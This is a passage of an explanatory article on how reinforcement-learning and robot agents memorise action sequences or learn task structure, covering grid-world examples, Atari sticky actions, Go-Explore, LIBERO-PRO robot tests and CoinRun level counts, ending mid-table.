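# Action sequences and task structure: what reinforcement-learning agents learn and how it generalises

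## What it means to learn an action sequence or the structure of a task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program is called an agent, and whatever it acts in, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a shopping website, is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action; the environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

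An agent can earn reward by repeating the particular moves that earned it during training, or by learning the structure of the task: which objects matter, how they interact, and which subgoals must come before others. As long as nothing changes, the agent's behaviour can look identical in both cases.

### How reward changes a policy

One attempt at a task is an episode, and the full record of an episode is a trajectory:

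$$\tau = \big[(s_0, a_0, r_0),\ (s_1, a_1, r_1),\ \dots,\ (s_T, a_T, r_T)\big]$$

Each inner bracket holds one step: $s$ is what the agent observes, $a$ the action it takes and $r$ the reward that follows. The sum of the rewards is the return, $R(\tau)$. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms, run a batch of episodes with the current policy $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ is the network's weights) and then shift the weights in the direction

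$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely at $s_t$, and the return sets the size of the change. In the simplest algorithm of the family, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, every action in a trajectory therefore gets reinforcement in proportion to the same return. If an agent turns in a useless circle and then wins, the update strengthens the circle along with the winning moves. Only over many episodes does the circle lose out, because trajectories without it earn as much or more.

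According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the overall effect is that actions leading to high returns become more likely and those leading to low returns become less likely. If failure earns zero, a failed episode adds nothing to the sum above, and its actions become less likely only because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. Most practical versions subtract an average return, so that below-average episodes directly lower the probability of their actions.

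This formula does not represent why an action worked. The derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. An agent can therefore improve without a model of its environment. The formula also covers only the observations that came up in training. On other observations, the network's behaviour is a by-product of how its weights happen to extend to new inputs, and no reward corrects it.

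### A room with a key, a locked door and a goal

For example, in Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a grid world in the MiniGrid collection, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. It can turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up an object and toggle a door. It observes a patch of seven by seven squares, its own heading, and the text "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and failing to reach it earns 0. Picking up the key and unlocking the door earn nothing by themselves. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states this explicitly for its own version of the room.

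MiniGrid normally places the door, wall, agent and goal at random, according to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022). Suppose that a designer instead trains an agent on a single room, five squares wide and three deep. A wall fills the middle column, with a locked door in its bottom square. The agent starts in the top left corner, facing right, with the key directly in front of it, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. The agent can solve the room in ten moves: pick up, turn right, forward, forward, turn left, forward, toggle, forward, forward, forward. With a limit of 100 steps, this earns a reward of 0.91.

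Three agents could all make these ten moves every time.

The list agent plays its actions in order and ignores what it observes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) equates this open-loop behaviour with memorising a good action sequence. Such behaviour could earn high scores in the fully deterministic Atari games used at the time.

The lookup agent stores a move for each position it encountered in training. A position must include the agent's heading, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Otherwise, the agent would stay in the first square and repeat the pick-up action indefinitely. The agent responds to the current observation at every step, so its behaviour is closed-loop.

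The rule agent is also closed-loop, but it chooses its actions based on the objects. It fetches the key, opens the door and goes to the goal, walking around whatever is in the way.

All three succeed in every training episode and earn the same 0.91. The table shows how they perform when something changes and they can't train further.

| Change | List agent | Lookup agent | Rule agent |
|---|---|---|---|
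| A push sends the agent back one square after its third move | Turns one row too high and walks into the wall. Fails | Has a stored move for that position and carries on. Succeeds | Heads for the door from where it stands. Succeeds |
| The key lies one square lower | Grasps at nothing and arrives at the door without a key. Fails | Tries to pick up the missing key until time runs out. Fails | Walks to the key. Succeeds |
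| New walls, with the door in the top row | Walks to where the door used to be. Fails | Walks to the old place and toggles bare wall until time runs out. Fails | Finds the door. Succeeds |
| The door needs a second key first | Stands at the locked door with one key. Fails | Does the same. Fails | Fetches one key and gets stuck, unless its rule covers every key. Usually fails |

A single test of this kind can mislead. If the push in the top row had sent the list agent one square to the right, it would still have reached the goal, because the locked door would have stopped it in the right place. The lookup agent's success depends on which positions it visited in training, because it has no stored move for any others.

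The bottom row needs more care because the task itself has changed. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives hand-written rules for MiniGrid, the first of which is to pick up a key if there is one in view and otherwise to move towards it. An agent that applied this rule before any other, and could carry two keys, would collect both and get through. "Fetch the key" and "fetch any key you see" are different accounts of the task, but they lead to the same behaviour in the training room and under the other three changes.

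Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, separate such changes systematically. In their grid world, Banyan, an agent combines and transforms objects to produce a goal object. New layouts change where the agent must walk, and new object assignments change which items it must use, but neither changes the order of the subgoals. A new "topology" changes which subgoals the agent must combine and in what order. The moved key and the new walls therefore leave the task's structure intact, while the second key changes it, so failing the test with the second key is weaker evidence of memorising than failing either of the other two.

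The same caution applies to an experiment with a real agent. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent for 500,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with two keys, one of which opened the door, and then switched which key worked. The agent's score fell almost to zero, which is what a random agent earns, and it needed about 300,000 further steps to settle at around 0.8, somewhat below its earlier level. This drop does not reveal what the agent had learned, because a replayed list of actions, a lookup table and the previously correct rule "fetch the yellow key" would all have failed at the switch.

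### A range with memorising at one end

Few trained networks fit any of the three exactly. One might handle a moved key in the left half of the room but fail in the right half, or cope with new walls only while the door stays the same colour. Memorising and understanding are better seen as the ends of a range, and an agent's place on it depends on how many changes, and what kinds, it can handle.

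An agent can react to observations without being near the understanding end. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Such an agent is closed-loop and plays very well, but it stops playing well if the opponent is made to stand still while the ball approaches. To check whether such changes simply make games harder, Blüml's team had people practise one of 15 games briefly and then play an altered version. People improved on 13 of the games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Because people also drew on a lifetime of other experience, the comparison is weak evidence about learning from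 the game alone, but it does rule out difficulty as the main reason for the agents' losses.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents that all reached the best possible reward on their training mazes differed drastically on unseen ones, depending partly on how many mazes they had trained on. Their training scores could not have revealed this difference, because policies that produce the same trajectories get the same return, and the update formula uses only the return to separate good policies from bad.

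Training on recorded examples leaves the same ambiguity. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, consider a language model that learns to press "buy" on a shopping site. It can predict that action by checking the product against the customer's request, or by noticing that a purchase usually follows once all the options are selected. When they replaced the request with the meaningless string "xxxx" and invited the model to ask questions, GPT-5.6-Sol still acted on the site in 94.6% of its responses. Similarly, a network in the key-and-door room can ignore its line of instructions without performing worse, because that line never changes.

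### Measuring generalisation

To place an agent on the range, a researcher has to test it in rooms it did not train on, and so has to define what counts as another room of the same kind. The usual way to do this formally is with a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the contextual version, which adds a variable $c$, the context, that is set at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The context can determine the starting state, the dynamics, the rewards and how things look, and only the set of available actions stays the same across contexts.

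In the grid room, $c$ is the random seed that determines the positions of the walls, key, door and goal. Each value of $c$ gives one scenario, a concrete instance of the task. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, works in the same way. The standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels.

Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the whole family, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ for the training and test contexts, and $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C})$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$. The generalisation gap is then

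$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

If the list agent succeeds in 100% of its training episodes and, say, 2% of held-out rooms, its gap in success rate is 98 points. The rule agent's gap is zero, but so is that of an untrained agent that reaches the goal by chance 2% of the time in both training and held-out rooms. The gap can also be small because the held-out scenarios happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their performance on the test scenarios and using the gap as an additional measure.

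### New scenarios and new environments

The gap formula compares scenarios that one environment can produce. No value of $c$ turns the grid room into a shopping website, because the website's observations, actions and rules are all different. Doing well on the website after training in the grid room would require transfer to a new environment, which is much harder than generalising to another scenario of the same one.

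In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured generalisation both within and across environments, using the same seven-billion-parameter language model. Training on only the easy tasks of WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its score on the hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on BabyAI, a grid world, raised its BabyAI score from 67.0 to 88.8 but cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, an example of negative transfer, where training on one task reduces performance on another. Moving from easy to hard tasks in one shop is a mild change, but the contrast is large enough to show that generalisation depends on what changes. A claim that varied training makes agents general can therefore be true of new layouts but false of new environments. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), developers often train language-model agents on a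 few environments and deploy them across far more, so the harder test of new environments is often the one that matters in practice.

### Three views of where structure comes from

Researchers disagree about what moves an agent from the list towards the rule.

One view is that varied training scenarios lead an agent to learn the structure of a task, because with enough different rooms, a list or lookup table becomes harder to learn than the rule that solves them all. Seth and colleagues pursue this idea by asking how much transfer the range of tasks can produce by itself, using basic learning algorithms.

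Others emphasise what the agent experiences within each scenario, because an agent that has explored a few rooms thoroughly, including wrong turns, has learned how to act in many of the situations it could face in a new room. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines this question through the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which some algorithms learn.

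A third group focuses on the design of the agent. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) attribute poor transfer to an inability to form sufficiently general abstractions. They want agents that can form concepts such as "journey", which keep the events, their types and their order but omit details like the colour of the car.

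## How agents trained on one scenario come to replay actions

An agent that trains on a single scenario learns a routine for that scenario and little else, and all three views try to explain how agents get past this failure. It can happen without any flaw in the learning algorithm, because a routine is as good a solution as any other when the scenario repeats exactly.

### Why the training signal permits a routine

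Machado and colleagues call an environment reproducible if it is deterministic, runs in episodes and always starts in the same state. The single room with the key and the locked door is reproducible, and so were the Atari games that researchers used for years to compare agents.

In such an environment, a policy that makes no random choices sees the starting state $s_0$ and picks an action, which leads to one particular state $s_1$, where it picks its next action, and so on. None of these steps can turn out differently on a second attempt. The policy therefore produces the same list of actions every time, and a program that plays this list blindly earns the same return:

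$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} R(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})$$

The left side is the best return of any policy that uses its observations, and the right side is the best return of any fixed list of actions. Because they are equal, an agent gains no extra reward by moving from the list towards the rule. Random exploration takes the agent off its route during training, which gives it some incentive to respond to what it observes. But the agent strays less as its policy becomes less random, so this incentive weakens.

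A neural network computes each action from the current observation rather than storing a list of actions, so to replay a list it needs some feature that tracks how much of the episode has passed. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a feature in the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and mapped which parts of the screen affected the agents' choices. The maps highlighted the timer and score display in the top left corner. An agent shown only this display still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level to which they had trained the ordinary agents.

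With the display blacked out during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The gains are modest, perhaps because other clues remained. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as the character advances. Agents trained on CoinRun, another platform game, also track the time left until the end of a level, so this behaviour is not unique to Sonic.

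Song and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why training does not weed out such features. Suppose that each observation encodes the true state twice, once in a way that is the same on every level and once in a way that changes from level to level. A policy can read the best action from either encoding, or blend the two:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{shared}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{level}}$$

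On a single training level, $a_{\text{shared}}$ and $a_{\text{level}}$ are the same action, so every value of $\alpha$ earns full reward. On a new level, the $a_{\text{level}}$ term becomes noise, and only $\alpha = 1$ still works. In a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from a random starting point provably cannot remove the level-specific part, so a generalisation gap must remain. In experiments with longer problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. A detailed screen therefore has more features that can mislead the agent than a sparse one.

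### The Brute, an algorithm that only memorises

Machado and colleagues tested how far memorising can go with the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit reproducible games. It has no neural network and stores its experience in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is the complete history of actions and observations up to that point. In a deterministic game, the actions determine the observations, so each node amounts to a list of actions.

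After each episode, the Brute adds the new nodes to the tree and works backwards from the last one to the root, updating the value of every action on the path:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $h$ is a history, $a$ the action taken, $r$ the reward and $h'$ the longer history that results. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so $\hat q$ is the return of the best continuation found so far. Trying each action once is enough, because the outcome never changes.

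In the next episode, the Brute replays its best game so far, with an occasional random action. If that action leads to a history it has never visited, it has no values for choosing actions and plays at random from then on. If the result beats its record, the backward update makes it follow the new path in later episodes. In the key-and-door room, the Brute would eventually reach the goal by chance, perhaps after 60 steps for a reward of 0.46, and would then replay those 60 moves with small deviations until it found a shorter path.

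This is a crude way to search. An agent that turns left and then right is back where it started, but the Brute treats this as a new history for which it has no data. According to Machado's team, it can still compete because individual actions have little impact in most Atari games, so an agent can do well by refining one promising path.

The researchers compared it with two learning agents on five games. Sarsa(λ) estimates the value of actions from hand-designed visual features, while DQN (deep Q-network) estimates it with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. Each algorithm played 50 million frames, and the table gives its average score over the last 100 episodes. The "sticky" columns come from a second round of training with noise added to the controls.

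| Game | Brute, repeatable | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), repeatable | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, repeatable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

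In the repeatable games, the Brute won easily at Asterix and scored about twice as much as either learning agent at Space Invaders. It did worse in the other three games and hardly scored at all in Freeway. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score in these games therefore did not prove that an agent had learned to respond to what happened in them.

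### Sticky actions

The noise in the second round works as follows. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the one it executed last. If the agent wanted to repeat that action anyway, this makes no difference. A fixed list is therefore only at risk where the action changes, and a list with $k$ changes runs exactly as written with probability

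$$0.75^k$$

A list of actions with 10 changes runs as written about 5.6% of the time, and one with 20 changes about 0.3%. The ten-move solution to the key-and-door room has six changes, so it runs as written 17.8% of the time. A slip at any of the six leaves the list agent short of the goal. If the toggle fails, for example, the agent walks into a locked door. The rule agent would toggle again because the door was still shut.

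In Atari games the formula overstates the damage to a list, because many changes of action can come a frame late without consequence. The Brute has the further problem that each slip can produce a history that is not in its tree, and the chance of meeting any particular history again shrinks exponentially with the history's length. The Brute therefore spends most of a noisy game in histories it has no record of, playing at random. It lost between 62% and 96% of its score in four games and fell to zero in Freeway.

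The learning agents' scores fell much less, by at most 19% in any game for Sarsa(λ) and at most 11% for DQN, which improved slightly in two games. In *Dopamine*, which introduces a software package for such experiments, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow but did not change which of the two was better. Rainbow seemed to benefit from sticky actions in Space Invaders, though.

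The agents in these comparisons trained with sticky actions from the start, so the results show that DQN can learn without a repeatable game, but not what it learns when the game is repeatable. Finding that out would require training without noise and testing with it. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer. It used HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks by mutation and selection, on 61 Atari games. Networks that had evolved to memorise did significantly worse under several mild kinds of noise. Networks that had trained with some noise scored lower in the repeatable games but held up better when conditions varied. In other tasks, however, training without noise is the better preparation.

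Some researchers had tried to prevent memorising by randomising only the start of the game. They made the agent wait for a random number of frames, or started it at a random point in a recorded human game. After that, the game is as predictable as before, and Machado's team report that methods like the Brute still perform well. An agent can memorise a separate list of actions for each starting point. Agents trained on a few scenarios may likewise memorise a solution to each.

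### When memorising is useful

A fixed list of actions can be a sensible solution. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces algorithms that learn fixed action sequences on purpose, on the grounds that many environments are perfectly predictable and that engineers already use open-loop control widely. An algorithm that learns a list has to choose only one action per time step, while one that learns a policy has to choose an action for every state the agent might encounter, and the number of states grows very quickly as more variables are needed to describe them. For a machine that repeats one movement under fixed conditions, the extra work of finding a policy may bring no benefit.

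Memorising can also be a first step towards something more robust. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for games in which rewards are so rare that ordinary agents never find them. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best list of actions that leads to each. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the simulator, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new situations to the archive. Unlike the Brute, it treats similar-looking screens as the same situation and keeps only the better of two routes to it.

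The resulting lists are as brittle as the Brute's. A second phase, called robustification, therefore trains a neural network with sticky actions switched on, and the network learns from the lists as it would from human demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game, the lists reached 24,758 points and the trained networks averaged 43,791 even with sticky actions. The previous best was 11,618. Across 11 hard games, the networks scored higher than the lists in seven, the same in one and lower in three, including Gravitar, where the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

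Go-Explore also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and was rewarded only for success. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames. After robustification, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

Lists of actions are convenient for Go-Explore but not essential. In another version, a policy learns to choose actions that return it to earlier situations, so robustification is unnecessary. With some hand-picked information about rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and was still improving when training ended. The version that starts from lists averaged 1.7 million points with the same information.

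Ecoffet and colleagues tested their Go-Explore agents with noisy controls, but in the same Atari game the agents had trained on. The results show that a memorised solution can be a good starting point for a closed-loop policy, but they don't show whether that policy would cope with a rearranged game.

### Closed-loop agents that still fail on easier games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues studied that question in other Atari agents, which they compared with human players. All the agents trained for 200 million frames with the same 25% chance of a repeated action, so none could have relied on replaying a list of actions. The researchers then edited the games' memory to create variants, most of which were easier than the original. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. Another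 variant moves the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice.

The agents lost much of their performance on most of these variants, while people generally improved. Sticky actions had forced the agents to respond to the screen, but not to the parts of it that matter. The agents had never trained on a road full of parked cars, so they had not learned what to do there, like the lookup agent in a new position.

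The agents may still have learned something general, since IMPALA scored above expert human level on average across the variants. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man also lowered people's scores, perhaps because they were tired or had learned routes for the old maze.

### Robot models that repeat their demonstrations

Some striking recent examples come from robotics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most of these models learned by imitating recordings of people steering the arm, not by trial and error with rewards. They therefore show how a large modern network replays actions, but they are not evidence that reinforcement learning causes it to. Imitation leaves the same ambiguity, because a model can match the recordings by relying on any cue that predicts the movement.

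LIBERO, the standard test for such models, has 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Their extended benchmark changes the appearance or position of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task.

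All three models had success rates above 90% on the original benchmark. When objects changed places or the task changed, their success rates fell to zero or close to it in almost every case. The best result with changed positions was 38%, by π0.5 on one of the four groups of tasks.

Zhou's team told a model to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still fetched the salad dressing. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when one instruction asked for both.

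*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason why such models neglect language. A demonstration that lasts $T$ frames supplies $T$ pairs of images and actions, but only one instruction. The images vary far more than the words, so a model can reduce its training error mainly by learning from the images. If each scene in the data usually comes with one task, the words add little information, like the fixed line of text in the key-and-door room.

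LIBERO-PRO's overall score hides the problem of models replaying demonstrated actions (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026, *RageVLA*). OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall even though it solved none of the tests with changed positions or tasks, because a model that repeats its demonstrations still does well when only the colours or the wording change.

The scores for changed tasks may be too low. The benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that does not change with the task, so a model can receive the old instruction while being scored on the new goal. In an independent test of π0.5, success rose from 0.04 to 0.26 when the model received the correct instruction. That test appeared in an online discussion thread, and Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions the published scores had used. The collapse under changed positions does not depend on which instructions were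 used, so it is the more reliable finding.

### Do the models adapt to the objects they lift?

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, October 2026) tested for replaying in a different way, by changing an object's weight. Six models carried out 23 LIBERO tasks with containers that were 8 to 25 times heavier than usual. For sealed containers, the instruction indicated the extra weight, for example by asking for the "full carton of milk". For mugs and bowls, the camera images showed coffee or soup inside.

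People lift heavy objects later and more slowly. To see whether the models did anything similar, Xu compared the ten commands that followed each grasp:

$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between normal and heavy episodes}}{\text{average difference between episodes of the same kind}}$$

An $R$ of about 1 means the heavier object changed the lift no more than rerunning the same task did. Most values were between 0.97 and 1.07, and success rates fell for every model.

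Three models changed their lift, but not in response to weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction included "full carton" ($R$ = 1.38 for vertical movement), but also when it included "empty carton" (1.35) or just "carton" (1.40). π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the container was visibly full.

The change in wording caused much of the drop in success rates. SmolVLA's rate fell from 0.71 to 0.12 with full containers, and nearly as far when only the name of the object changed. Across all six models, the added weight lowered the rate by at most another 0.08 compared with the "empty" wording.

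Xu suggests that the models fail to adapt because the demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeds and may favour one way of lifting many different objects. LIBERO also gives every object the same density, so weight never varied independently of size in the training data, and the models had no opportunity to learn how to lift a full carton. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence of rote replay than an arm reaching for a bottle that is no longer there.

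### Training on rearranged scenes

If models repeat movements because each object always stood in the same place, then moving the objects during training should help. In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal tried this with RageVLA, a robot model with 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and linked each phase to the object it involved. They then put the objects in new positions and moved the recorded path of the gripper along with them:

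$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\, \big(T_{\text{object}}\big)^{-1}\, T_{\text{gripper}}$$

Each $T$ describes a pose (a position and orientation), and a tilde marks the new scene. The inverse expresses the gripper's path relative to the object's old pose, and the first factor moves that path to the object's new pose. The researchers replayed every new demonstration in the simulator and kept it only if it completed the task, which left 132,610 for training. A separate vision component gives the model a list of the objects and their positions.

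RageVLA scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier model of this type. On the tests with changed positions or tasks, RageVLA averaged 0.55, while the published average for π0.5 is 0.11. If π0.5 had received the correct instructions, its average would probably have been about 0.25.

A further test moved the target object by a set distance along one side of the table, with 200 episodes for each distance:

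| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 14 cm | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 21 cm | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 28 cm | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.45 |

At 35 cm, the object was out of the arm's reach in half of the episodes, and RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the rest. In the other direction, its success rate fell to about 50% at 28 cm.

The results for π0.5 suggest that such models do more than replay movements. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of the episodes in which the object was 14 cm from its old spot, where a fixed sequence of movements aimed at that spot would rarely pick it up. The model adjusts to what it observes, but only near the positions it was trained on, so it is closer to the lookup agent than to the list agent.

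To check that RageVLA uses the object positions it receives, Singh and Kanjilal replaced each one with another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. The success rate fell from 0.965 to 0.215 in the original layouts, where a memorised movement would have worked.

The improvement was uneven. On the group of tasks where π0.5 scored 38% with changed positions, RageVLA scored 36%. The rearranged training scenes did not vary the colours or textures of objects, and in one group of longer tasks RageVLA succeeded in only 45% of episodes with altered objects, compared with 92% for π0.5. This fits the idea that a model comes to depend on whatever its training holds constant, although π0.5 also had far more prior training on images. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the changes to the training data and the model's inputs separately, so the improvement could come from the random layouts,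 the explicit list of positions, or both.

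## The view that varied scenarios make structure easier to learn than memorised actions

RageVLA trains on rearranged scenes, applying the older idea that enough variety makes a rule easier to learn than a separate solution for each scenario. Researchers usually get this variety from procedural generation, in which a program builds every scenario from a random seed, as MiniGrid does with its rooms.

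### Why variety should favour the rule

One argument is about storage. Suppose that a scenario takes $T$ steps to solve and that the agent has $A$ possible actions at each step. Recording one choice takes $\log_2 A$ bits, so recording a solution to each of $N$ scenarios takes about

$$N \cdot T \cdot \log_2 A \ \text{ bits}$$

With 20 steps and four actions, one scenario costs 40 bits and 10,000 scenarios cost 400,000. A rule such as "fetch the key, open the door, go to the goal" has a fixed cost of $K$ bits, however many rooms it covers. It becomes the cheaper solution once

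$$N > \frac{K}{T \log_2 A}$$

If the rule took 5,000 bits, which is an assumed figure, this would happen at 125 scenarios.

This estimate of what memorising requires could be too low, because the agent must also recognise which scenario it is in and may need to store moves for positions off its usual route. It could also be too high, because solutions overlap. If most levels of a game require running right and jumping, a network can learn that habit and store only the exceptions.

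Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues use a version of this argument in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They hypothesise that a network with memory will learn to adapt to its surroundings if the training environments are too varied for it to store a separate solution for each in its finite capacity.

The other argument is about the updates that training makes to the network. Let $g_i$ be the change in the weights that would raise the return in scenario $i$. Split it into a part $s$ that helps in every scenario and a part $u_i$ that helps only in scenario $i$. Averaged over a batch of scenarios, the update is

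$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

Walking towards the key raises the return in every room, so it belongs to $s$. Turning right on the second move raises the return in some rooms and lowers it in others, so those changes largely cancel in the average. If the $u_i$ are about equally large and point in unrelated directions, the length of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 scenarios it is a tenth of its length with one, and with 10,000 a hundredth.

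However, a large network can store the scenario-specific changes in different weights. Each change then grows about $N$ times more slowly than the shared part, but it still grows if the same scenarios recur. A fixed set of scenarios may therefore only delay memorising, whereas an endless supply prevents it because no scenario recurs. The delay can still be enough, because once the shared rule earns full reward in every scenario, there are no better episodes left to reinforce and the pressure to memorise fades.

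### Networks with room to memorise

Neither argument proves that an agent will learn the rule. Gradient training raises the return, but it doesn't minimise the number of bits in the solution. A network with enough capacity could memorise thousands of scenarios even if a rule would be far more compact.

Zhang and colleagues tested this capacity in their mazes, where agents collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. In an altered version, each object's reward had a 50% chance of changing sign. The signs stayed the same whenever a maze came up again, so an agent could memorise them but not predict them from a rule. The table shows the average reward of the three best agents with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, on the simplest mazes. The maximum is 2.1.

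| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training mazes | Ordinary rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The network could memorise the random rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. But when the rewards in 1,000 mazes were consistent, the same network performed nearly as well in new mazes as in the ones it was trained on. A shortage of storage therefore cannot explain why it generalised, and the argument from shared updates fits the result better.

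A larger convolutional network memorised more of the 10,000 random mazes, scoring 1.6, and generalised from ordinary mazes about as well as the smaller one. A fully connected network, which has no built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, scored only 1.6 on new mazes after training on 1,000 ordinary ones. The number of scenarios an agent needs therefore depends on its design.

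Zhang's team also tried sticky actions and random starting positions during training, but agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly on the smaller sets of mazes. So although this kind of noise stops agents from relying on a fixed list of actions, it does not replace training on different scenarios.

### Counting levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers began routinely asking how many scenarios are enough after *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin, the only reward, at the far right without touching an obstacle. A seed determines each level, so the researchers could choose exactly how many levels an agent trained on.

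The researchers trained agents on eight fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on one unlimited supply of levels. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the whole experiment five times. They compared a simple three-layer network with a deeper one taken from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the sets.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
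|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
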